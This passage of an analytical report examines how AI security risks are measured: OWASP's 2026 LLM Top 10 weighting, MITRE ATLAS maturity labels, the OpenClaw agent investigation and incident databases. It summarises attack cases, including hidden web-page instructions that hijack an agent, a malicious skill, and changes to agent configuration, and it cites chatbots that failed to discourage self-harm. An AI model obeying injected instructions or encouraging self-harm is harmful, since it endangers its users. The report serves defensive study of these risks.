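|---|---|
| Defenses stop the attacks | Logs show many attempts, and more of them succeed where defenses are weak |
| Classifiers label the consequence | People who reread the records and label cause and consequence separately find many more injections |
| Victims do not notice | Investigators find unreported attacks in a random sample of applications |
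| Flaws lack CVE numbers | Companies' private bug reports contain many injection flaws that public catalogs lack |
| Practitioners overrate the danger | Logs show few attempts, and few attacks succeed even against weak defenses |

Rereading the records would be the easiest test, since OWASP already has them. Several explanations could be true at once, but rereading a sample of a few hundred would at least show how much of the gap comes from labeling.

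### The case for a quarter

ReversingLabs reports that the project leads gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could wrongly override the practitioners' judgment. They wanted the data to be able to move an entry, but not to rewrite the list.

This caution is reasonable. OWASP's web list can rely more on data because its contributors report how many applications they tested. None of the accounts of the 2026 language model list describes a comparable measure of exposure. A category could have many records because the flaw is common, or because people use the affected kind of application heavily.

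But it is odd to give the records the same weight in every category. The project leads believe the count for prompt injection is misleadingly low, but treat the count for misinformation as a warning that practitioners should heed. This is partly justified, because a high count is harder to explain away than a low one, which has many possible causes. But if OWASP has reason to distrust the data for one category, it could give the records less weight there and more where reporting is better.

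OWASP would also need to apply the defense effect consistently. Improper Output Handling, in which an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to last. HackerDNA says it fell because web developers already know how to prevent it. Patel told ReversingLabs that it fell only because the risks above it became more urgent. If good defenses also kept its count low, OWASP should have made the same allowance for it as for prompt injection. The difference may be that developers can fix output handling but cannot fully fix prompt injection. That is a judgment about the future, which incident counts don't measure.

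Because practitioners read about incidents, agreement between their votes and the incident record is weaker confirmation than it looks. Some practitioners also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...* that Wilson co-led the project and is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and supports the project, said in OWASP's announcement that judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly on Excessive Agency. Respan reports that OWASP had the most confidence in Sensitive Information Disclosure.

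Averaging also hides disagreements between the two rankings. Patel observed that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the records measure something else. A combined score has no clear unit, and a reader who sees only that misinformation ranked seventh cannot tell that it was near the bottom of one ranking and near the top of the other. OWASP's document says that the disagreements "taught us more than the agreements did". Printing both rankings beside the combined one, along with the order under a 50/50 split, would let readers see how much the final order depends on the weights.

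### Wider categories but no new ones

The incident data helped reorder the list but did not add a category. According to Respan, OWASP put newer attacks into existing entries. It placed instructions hidden in images or audio under Prompt Injection, and the swapping of one model file for another under Supply Chain. Attacks that use fine-tuning, a later stage of training, to remove a model's safety behavior went under Data and Model Poisoning, and insecure code written by AI assistants went under Improper Output Handling. OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain.

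Even so, the list may lack a category that ranked high by incident count. Prompt injection missed the top ten by that count, so at least ten other categories ranked above it, but the final list has only nine others. OWASP must therefore have left out at least one candidate with more records than prompt injection, and at least two if prompt injection was twelfth. The accounts of the list do not name these candidates. They could be narrow topics that OWASP merged into other entries, or dangers that voters did not consider important.

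System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure, which covers everything an application gives a model without showing it to the user. This includes the system prompt, descriptions of the tools the model can use, and company policies that the application looks up. The new name describes the danger better because any of this material can leak. Invicti explains that an attacker who learns which tools exist can plan a more precise attack, and that a password in the hidden text is itself a leak. An SC Media article produced with OWASP adds that developers should assume outsiders can discover this material and should not rely on its secrecy to control access. None of the accounts attributes the change in this category to the incident records.

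OWASP also replaced the links under each entry with a single appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks. Invicti lists them:

- MITRE's ATLAS, its ATT&CK matrix of conventional cyberattacks, and its CWE dictionary
- the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and NIST's AI 600-1, a companion document on generative AI
- the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group
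- OWASP's own list for agents, its guide to data security for generative AI, and its scoring system for AI vulnerabilities

The appendix records which version of each framework OWASP used. Anyone citing the Top 10 also needs to specify the version, because LLM06 changed from Excessive Agency in 2025 to Unbounded Consumption in 2026. A mapping helps auditors see that two frameworks cover the same danger, but it adds evidence of that danger only if the other framework is based on its own evidence.

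## How MITRE ATLAS grades attack techniques by evidence

MITRE's ATLAS, one of the nine frameworks in OWASP's appendix, links attack techniques to case studies. Since September 2025, MITRE has also labeled each technique according to whether researchers, red teams or real attackers have used it. MITRE does not rank the techniques or estimate how often anyone uses them.

### Tactics, techniques and case studies

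ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, or attacker's goal, and divides some techniques into sub-techniques. For instance, Search Open Technical Databases covers attackers who read published research to learn how an organization uses AI, and it has sub-techniques for journals and conference papers, pre-print repositories, and technical blogs. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are defenses against particular techniques. A case study describes one attack or test step by step and matches the steps to techniques, so a single study can be evidence for several techniques.

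MITRE built the matrix with Microsoft and other contributors, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a page from a security training company. It began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (ML stands for machine learning), and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021. MITRE based it on ATT&CK, its older matrix of ordinary computer attacks. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, 14 of the 16 tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two concern the AI model itself. AI Model Access ranges from sending questions to a public service to knowing a model's full internals. AI Attack Staging is preparation, such as training a stand-in model to rehearse an attack on.

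MITRE copied ATT&CK's layout for ATLAS but not its rule for admitting techniques. MITRE's *Contribute*, the page for people who want to add to ATT&CK, limits that matrix to behavior observed in real attacks and excludes techniques that only a laboratory or a red team has tried. ATLAS admits both kinds of technique. Under ATT&CK's rule, a matrix of attacks on AI would probably have been nearly empty in 2020, and defenders of a new technology have good reason to prepare before criminals attack it. As a result, though, much of ATLAS depends on what researchers chose to attack. A demonstration is stronger evidence than a vote, because the attack has to work, but it doesn't establish that any criminal wants to use it.

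### From proposal to publication

Anyone can submit new case studies or comment on existing entries through the ATLAS website. MITRE also runs a separate database where organizations can report attacks on their AI systems. An older MITRE fact sheet mentions protected or anonymized reporting, which could bring in attacks that never reach the news. Companies can also join MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with member companies.

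The ATLAS website checks that uploaded case studies follow the required format, according to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data* reproduces. This check can catch missing fields, but it doesn't test whether the claims are true. MITRE then chooses what to publish. The security company Trend Micro, whose case study MITRE accepted in 2025, wrote that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. That could be because MITRE is selective or because it receives few submissions, and we would need the number of rejections to know which.

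MITRE asks ATT&CK contributors for references showing where real attackers used a technique. Contributors must also name the closest existing technique and explain how theirs differs. Neither the ATLAS README nor Cunningham and Dotter, who describe a new submission process for ATLAS, set out an equivalent standard or identify who decides which submissions to accept. In practice, the definition of the lowest maturity label sets a minimum, since somebody must at least have shown in research that the technique works.

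Modify AI Agent Configuration, a technique in which an attacker changes an agent's settings, has gone through most of this process in public. MITRE published it in September 2025 as part of a batch it developed with the security company Zenity. The release notes give only its name. In February 2026, MITRE used the technique to classify part of a newly discovered attack on an AI agent called OpenClaw. It labeled the technique "demonstrated" but listed its mitigations as "Still Under Investigation". A technique can therefore enter the matrix and get a case study before MITRE has settled on a defense.

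### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the release notes for version 5.0.0, introduced the maturity field with three levels:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team exercise, or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, has shown that the technique is effective.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used the technique against an AI system in a real incident.

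McGregor and colleagues used altered street signs as an example of a weakness nobody had exploited, and the same example can illustrate the difference between the grades. The technique would be feasible if it fooled an image classifier in a laboratory, demonstrated if it fooled a car's complete driving system on a test track, and realized once somebody altered a sign on a public road to mislead passing cars.

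The levels reflect the evidence for a technique, not how hard it is or how much damage it does. In the July 2026 file, searching journals and conference proceedings is rated "feasible", while searching pre-print repositories is rated higher, as "demonstrated". Attackers can clearly read journals, so the lower rating presumably means that MITRE has no record of anyone doing so in a red team exercise or real attack.

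A technique can also have a higher label than its sub-techniques. Search Open Technical Databases is "demonstrated", though two of its three sub-techniques are only "feasible". Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which covers collecting public models, data and related software, is "realized", but its sub-technique for datasets is only "demonstrated". A reader who wants to know whether attackers have used a specific method therefore needs the sub-technique's label.

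The notes for version 5.0.0 give totals for tactics, techniques and case studies, but not for the three levels. Since each technique in the data file has a label, MITRE could easily publish a total for each level with every release. These totals would be more informative than the overall number of techniques, which can rise because a researcher published a paper. A rise in the number of realized techniques would mean that attackers had done something new, or at least that MITRE had learned of it.

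### Which case studies are real attacks

MITRE also divides its case studies into incidents and exercises. *AI Security Reference*, a site that republishes ATLAS data, lists a December 2022 attack on the machine learning library PyTorch as an incident and a 2019 case involving OpenAI's GPT-2 model as an exercise.

Secondary accounts often omit this distinction. CyberDefenders describes the case studies as "real attacks on real systems", and the training organization EC-Council refers to "57 real-world case studies". But CyberDefenders opens its page with an exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked one of the company's internal models. All four OpenClaw studies that MITRE added in 2026 also describe work by security researchers. The 57 case studies are therefore not all attacks by criminals.

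Even the cases that MITRE classifies as incidents differ in kind. One of them, SesameOp, involved OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants into other software. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the attackers used this legitimate service as a hidden channel for controlling a backdoor. The service was their tool rather than their target, so someone counting attacks on AI systems would have to decide whether to include the case.

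### Growth since 2021

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | | 13 |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The 2021 figures come from two pages of MITRE's change log, *June 2021* (2021) and *October 2021* (2021), and the version 5.0.0 figures come from that version's release notes. The version 5.1.0 figures come from Vectra AI, a security company, which credits MITRE's change log. For May 2026, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived summary of MITRE's data file, confirms the 16 tactics and 101 techniques. The number of case studies comes from CyberDefenders, and the number of mitigations from EC-Council. The July 2026 file still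 has 16 tactics and lists May 27 as the date it was last modified, so the May totals probably still held in July.

EC-Council puts the number of ATLAS techniques at 170, which appears to include sub-techniques. Counted the same way, version 5.1.0 had 140, so the increase over half a year was about 21%. Comparing 170 with the 84 techniques in version 5.1.0, which exclude sub-techniques, would wrongly suggest that ATLAS had doubled.

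Vectra AI's page also misidentifies the tactic that MITRE added in late 2025. It names Command and Control, but MITRE's file dates that tactic to April 2024. Lateral Movement, which covers attackers moving from one part of an AI environment to another, is the tactic that dates from October 2025.

The number of tactics is nearly the same in every row, but MITRE rebuilt this part of the matrix over that period. In 2021 it imported 14 tactics from ATT&CK. Of the 14 ATT&CK-based tactics in the July 2026 file, ten have a creation date of January 24, 2022, and the other four date from October 2023 or later. So the total probably fell to 12 in early 2022 and then rose back to 16.

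MITRE added 18 case studies to ATLAS between October 2021 and September 2025, and then 24 in the next eight months. Vectra AI attributes the rapid growth of ATLAS to AI threats evolving faster. That may be part of the reason, but MITRE was also putting more effort into the matrix. In 2024 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense started the Secure AI project, in which member companies help to expand ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter credit the phase of the project that ended in April 2026 with more than 20 case studies and more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

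The project also made it easier to submit material and moved ATLAS to monthly releases, while MITRE updates ATT&CK only about every six months. More frequent releases shorten the time before an attack appears in the matrix. With more people looking for techniques and fewer obstacles to submitting them, ATLAS would have grown even if attackers had done nothing new.

### The agent techniques developed with Zenity

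MITRE's September 2025 notes list 15 new entries, seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, and describe the release's new material on AI agents as developed in collaboration with Zenity. Vectra AI counts 14, perhaps because one of the 15 came from elsewhere. The entries are:

- AI Agent Context Poisoning, with sub-techniques for an agent's memory and for a single conversation thread
- Discover AI Agent Configuration, with sub-techniques for embedded knowledge, tool definitions and activation triggers
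- Modify AI Agent Configuration
- Credentials from AI Agent Configuration
- RAG Credential Harvesting
- Data from AI Services, with sub-techniques for RAG databases and for agent tools
- Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation
- a "triggered" sub-technique of LLM Prompt Injection

The batch reflects expert judgment about how finely to divide the subject. OWASP's 2025 list dealt with agents mainly by widening one category, Excessive Agency. MITRE wasn't limited to ten entries, so it could list reading an agent's settings, changing them and stealing passwords from them as separate techniques. These distinctions help defenders decide what to monitor. Zenity knows the subject well, but it sells agent security, so it also benefits when a standard reference describes many ways to attack agents.

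Five of the seven techniques reappeared in MITRE's OpenClaw report five months later. This suggests that MITRE and Zenity had drawn useful distinctions. But it is only modest evidence that they foresaw what criminals would do, because the OpenClaw cases were demonstrations and MITRE's analysts classified them using a matrix that already contained these techniques.

In the same release, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and printed the old name beside the new one. OWASP had dropped its plugin category from the 2025 list, leaving readers to work out where the content went. MITRE can also keep a technique's number when its name changes. AML.T0000 is now "Search Open Technical Databases" but was called "Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials" in an earlier copy of the data held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center. A company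 that recorded the number in an old audit can still find the entry, whereas OWASP reuses numbers such as LLM06 for different risks.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can make decisions and carry out tasks across a user's systems without continuous supervision. On February 9, MITRE (2026) published a short report on it, based on four cases from roughly the previous two weeks.

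| Date in 2026 | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| January 25 | Hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces were open to the public internet, and a researcher could reach login credentials through them |
| January 26 | A malicious add-on, or "skill", in a public registry could run code on a user's computer |
| February 1 | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of a user's computer (CVE-2026-25253) |
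| February 3 | Hidden instructions on a web page could give an attacker lasting control of the agent |

MITRE calls these "critical incidents", but security researchers were behind all four, and the report describes no criminal attack. The editors of the AI Incident Database would probably file most of them as issues. The exposed control interfaces came closest to actual harm, since the credentials behind them apparently belonged to real users.

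In the January 26 case, the researchers' skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. This is the only figure in the report that might suggest how many people were at risk. But the researchers had exploited flaws in the registry to create a "false sense of trust" in the skill, so the number may partly reflect that manipulation and is a poor estimate of how many people installed it.

MITRE reports discovering seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't mark which seven they are. The report's table of techniques mixes new entries with older ones, including the five from the Zenity batch. Vectra AI names two techniques that MITRE added in February 2026, Escape to Host and Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool. Only Escape to Host is in the report's table, so it is probably one of the seven.

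A maturity label in this table applies to a technique wherever it occurs, so it doesn't show whether anyone has used the technique against a particular product. Eight of the ten techniques are labeled "demonstrated" and two "realized". One of the "realized" techniques is compromise of the AI supply chain, which appears beside a description of how OpenClaw's skills run with the agent's full privileges. A reader could conclude that criminals had already attacked OpenClaw users through skills, but MITRE explains that attackers or researchers had used the techniques elsewhere.

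Prompt injection appears to be labelled "demonstrated" in the table. If so, MITRE was using its middle label in February 2026 for the risk that OWASP's voters ranked first. That fits the low count for prompt injection in OWASP's records, but it doesn't help explain why the count is low, because several of the rival explanations would also account for MITRE's label.

The main advantage of the investigation was speed. MITRE published its report 15 days after the first case and six days after the last. It could publish this quickly because a technique needs only one good case to enter the matrix, while a ranking needs a vote or a body of data. MITRE can therefore update the matrix soon after a new product appears, but the first evidence will usually come from researchers.

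### Maturity is not likelihood

MITRE's report treats maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". A technique that criminals have used is more likely to be practical and worthwhile for them than one known only from a paper. But a single case is enough for any maturity label. Suppose a criminal used technique A once in 2021, and red teams this year tried technique B on 100 agents and succeeded against 90. A would be labeled "realized" and B only "demonstrated", although a company that runs agents should probably deal with B first.

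A realized technique also has no obvious way to lose its label, because the definition refers to something an attacker has done, which remains true even if every vendor fixes the weakness. Adding the date of the most recent known use would help, and MITRE could often take it from the case studies. The modification dates in the data file are no substitute, because the first several techniques all have the same date, May 27, 2026, which suggests a general edit rather than new evidence about each one.

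The report also graphs the four attacks and recommends concentrating on the techniques that recur, such as prompt injection and changes to an agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". The graph is useful for deciding where to put a defense, because blocking a step that several attacks share would interrupt all of them. It is weak evidence about which techniques are most likely, because it covers only four cases and researchers tend to look for new or striking attacks, while criminals may prefer more ordinary ones.

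The choice of contributors also affects what ATLAS covers. Of the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank, five are banks and four are security companies. The 16 include Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) named a similar group for the first round of the project, including HiddenLayer, an AI security company whose researchers later produced the February 3 OpenClaw case. These companies see attacks that outsiders don't, and banks have a strong interest in effective defenses. The matrix may still have less coverage of attacks against schools, small firms or individuals, who are not represented in the project.

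MITRE has little reason to remove techniques because ATLAS can keep growing, whereas a new entry in OWASP's list has to displace an old one. The September 2025 notes list additions and a renaming but no removals. An obsolete technique does little harm in a reference work, but it is more of a problem for a company that uses the matrix as a checklist and has to work through about 170 entries.

The maturity filter that MITRE added to the website shortens the checklist, but a company that looked only at realized techniques would have skipped most of the entries in the OpenClaw table, including changes to an agent's configuration and the poisoning of its memory. Attackers have had years to try techniques on older kinds of AI system, so the lack of a realized label is somewhat reassuring for those systems. For agents, the missing label mostly reflects how new they are, so companies that deploy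 them should include the demonstrated techniques too.

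## How incident databases record events and what their counts mean

In ATLAS, a single attack can raise a technique's maturity label. Incident databases hold thousands of cases, so people are inclined to count them. Whether a rising count indicates rising danger depends on how cases enter the database, how editors separate one case from the next, and how heavily people were using the systems involved.

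### Three databases

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) as prominent and actively maintained. Members of the public submit reports to both databases, and editors review them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead collects its material automatically from the news.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
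|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Public submissions, mostly news and trade media | Daily automated news collection |
| Who decides | Human editors | Human editors | Language models |
| What qualifies | A specific event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or near harm | Incidents and controversies that involve AI, algorithms or automation | An event in which AI led to harm (incident) or plausibly could (hazard) |
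| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | More than 2,200 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The AIAAIC figure comes from Golpayegani and colleagues. The other two come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the record depends heavily on what a fairly small group of people reads.

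The editors then apply five tests from Atherton and McGregor's guide. The tests require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company collects employee data for an AI program and exposes it through ordinary careless access controls, the event does not qualify. An invented legal citation qualifies once a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if someone catches it in a draft.

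Judging by its name, AIAAIC has a wider scope than the AI Incident Database, since it may include controversies that involve no harm and automated systems that don't use AI. That could help explain why it is larger, though the two databases also have different contributors and editors.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process with almost no human judgment about individual cases. Event Registry, a news service, groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label among the articles can replace the event's label. Finally, another model compares the new event with the ten most similar entries to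 determine whether to merge it with any of them.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. If a victim's family sues a year after a death, the monitor will probably create a second entry, whereas Atherton and McGregor would attach the lawsuit to the existing incident. The OECD's total is so much larger partly because of this limit and partly because the monitor searches the news much more widely.

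The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine learning techniques with language models, and has been relabeling earlier entries since. Until it finishes, a difference between counts from before and after that date may reflect the new method. The current rate of new entries is unclear because the OECD's page gives the daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

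### Where one incident ends and another begins

Dutch tax authorities used a risk prediction system and wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the government. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for this. It also has separate entries for individual crashes of Tesla cars, and another for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. These choices are all defensible, but they give the Dutch scandal the same weight in a count as one car crash.

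Paeth and colleagues, who helped to edit the database, also use the Dutch case to show that an incident's start and end can be hard to date. Nobody outside the tax authority knows exactly when the faulty components came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm ended because some of the children went into foster care. A disinformation campaign can run for months across several countries. Atherton and McGregor's guide allows one entry for such a campaign and another for a single episode within it, if the episode is useful to look up separately, so the same deepfake can appear in two entries.

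Some harms are visible only in a whole population. One incident concerns a finding that YouTube recommended election fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. No individual viewer was clearly harmed, but Paeth and colleagues consider polarization a harm to society, and the editors included the incident.

Repeated failures are also difficult to record. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations will give many such answers a day if it has enough users, and no editor could write up every case. McGregor and colleagues proposed recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident when they involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. This saves work, but a count of only the main incidents leaves out the repeats.

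Facts can also be permanently missing. Companies may not have kept logs, and no one can observe whether a person would have come to harm without the AI. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report.

Editors date an incident by when it happened, if they can. Otherwise they may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the article. Articles and lawsuits often appear long after the event, so the count for a recent year will keep growing for some time. The rules also change. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as a "growing rule set", and the second version of its guide dates only from October 2026.

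### Labels added afterwards

An incident entry describes what happened, but researchers who want to compare incidents need labels for the kind of harm, its severity and its cause. These labels can depend a lot on who assigns them, as CSET's labels for the AI Incident Database show.

CSET created its first scheme in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, annotators rated 46 of them "negligible" in severity and six "severe". They also recorded whether each incident had caused harm or nearly caused it, choosing "harm caused" for 41, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear" for 44.

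After a year of annotation, CSET rebuilt the scheme around a distinction between tangible and intangible harm. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm, but usually cannot directly observe intangible harm, such as a child's distress at a violent video. Annotators had disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish soccer club's automated camera repeatedly mistook a referee's bald head for the ball and missed much of the match. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

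For tangible harm, the new scheme separates events, near misses and risks that have yet to cause harm. For intangible harm, CSET dropped the distinction between actual and potential harm because the news reports rarely contained enough detail to make it. CSET also limited its intangible categories to harmful content, unequal treatment and violations of rights. Under the first scheme, annotators had labeled 18 incidents "psychological harm". The new scheme has no such category, so someone comparing the two sets of labels could think that psychological harm had disappeared.

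Two annotators labeled each incident independently and others reviewed their work, a careful but slow process. CSET labeled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so its second scheme covers only about a fifth of the current database.

Researchers at MIT now use a language model to label the reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has 13 categories of harm. Ten are adapted from CSET's, and MIT added three, including psychological harm. The tracker rates each incident in every category from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Incidents with no reported harm in a category are also rated "negligible", so the number of "negligible" ratings is not a count of minor harms.

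### Why a count is not a risk

Mengesha and colleagues point out that an incident count mixes at least three things: how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how often the harm gets into the record. As a formula:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

Suppose use of a system doubles and reporters become twice as likely to write about its failures, while its developer makes it twice as safe.

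| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 50 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 4% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 |

The count doubles, although the number of people harmed is the same and each use is half as dangerous. The count can also stay at 20 while the number of people harmed doubles. This happens if use doubles, the system gets no safer, and journalists lose interest and report only 1% of the harms.

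Users of the data need different parts of the formula, which they can't get from the count alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know the harm per use, while a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire may care more about the total harm.

Reporting propensity depends on six steps. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half the cases pass each step, fewer than 2% enter the database.

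Some harms are much more likely than others to enter an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking answer from an American chatbot to enter one easily, because it goes viral and the company responds. A credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear, because no single victim can afford to sue and no reporter notices the pattern.

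Trends in incident counts are usually safer to interpret than totals because, if the share of incidents that gets reported stays the same from year to year, a doubled count means that harm has doubled. But media interest in AI, which affects reporting, has changed a great deal in recent years, and it may have changed faster for some harms than for others.

The formula also assumes that each recorded incident represents one harm. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries in the AI Incident Database about deepfake investment scams in the United States in 2025, and estimated that these represented between 23 and 970,166 harms. With a range that wide, readers can infer almost nothing about the number of victims from the number of entries.

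Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use incident counts to compare safety unless they have a sound measure of exposure and a clear account of what the database misses. An insurer pricing AI risks, a use mentioned in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would therefore need much information from outside the database.

### A framework for separating harm from exposure

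Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate these quantities separately. An analyst starts with a narrow question, abbreviated SORT, of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count and T is the timeframe. The analyst therefore has to specify the unit, such as a person, a conversation or a vehicle.

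The analyst then estimates both harm and exposure for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

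In this framework, incident databases mainly supply a minimum at the second tier, since the true number of harms cannot be lower than the number already recorded. The framework ranks expert elicitation below even patchy data, roughly the opposite of OWASP, which gives votes three times the weight of records. But OWASP ranks many dangers against one another, including some that have hardly begun to cause harm, while this framework measures change in one harm that analysts can already define.

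Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per unit of exposure. The directions of the two trends then determine the class:

| | Harm per unit of exposure rises | Harm per unit of exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the result is "unclassifiable". The classes describe direction, not size. A harm can be classed as "mitigating" while the total number of victims grows, if use grows faster than harm per use falls.

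To allow for error, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many random values from these ranges and classifies each draw. The result is a percentage for each class, with extra weight for "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt.

### The case of chatbots and self-harm

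The framework's main example is conversations in which American users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved an AI system that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, both about individual suicides, which represented two harms. For 2025 it found 12 entries, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three were reports of safety tests, and three were broader accounts. Two of the broader accounts produced almost the entire increase. One was an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The other, which accounted for much of the apparent increase, was a statistic OpenAI published on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal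 thinking.

The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw count rose nearly tenfold, but the cleaned counts are too small to establish any trend. The framework's software is supposed to abstain when either period has fewer than three matches, which would also rule out a trend from the two AI Incident Database entries for 2024.

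For better estimates, Mengesha and colleagues turned to other sources:

1. They used ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic to estimate the number of Americans who used chatbots each week. This rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
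3. OpenAI had also published test results on how its models respond to difficult conversations of this kind. From these, the researchers estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. Multiplying the conversations by these shares gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure therefore tripled, while harm grew about 1.7-fold. The share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, so the case counts as mitigating. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the framework assigns weights of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". Mengesha and colleagues describe their confidence as medium.

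The incident records had almost no effect on this result because they only established a minimum of about 10,000 harms for 2025, far below the estimate of 4 million. They were still useful for showing what the harm looks like and for framing a precise question.

The percentages may also misstate the uncertainty. The framework treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but here the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a share. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high and the ratio would not change. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results and the assumption that they apply to real conversations and to other companies' products. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so the 60% figure may be too high for ordinary ones. The improvement could still be real,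 but the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations is much less reliable.

Annual totals also don't show how the number of harmful conversations changed during 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, despite a sevenfold increase in users. The yearly total rose because use grew quickly before the safer models arrived. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

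An average over all users may also miss the people most at risk. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps such as Character.AI. These apps have fewer users than ChatGPT and tend to agree with what users tell them. Chatbots as a whole could become safer while these apps became more dangerous, and detecting this would require a separate question about teenagers.

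### Driverless cars and deliberate attacks

The framework works better for driverless cars because companies in the United States have had to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration since 2021. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. "Mitigating" received a weight of 91%.

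The mileage is less certain than the crash count. For 2025, the researchers estimated total mileage by scaling up the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its market share: its 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. The share of crash reports does not measure how much Waymo drove. Using 68% alone would reduce the 2025 mileage to about 137 million and raise the crash rate to about 7.5 per million miles, which is still lower than the 2024 rate.

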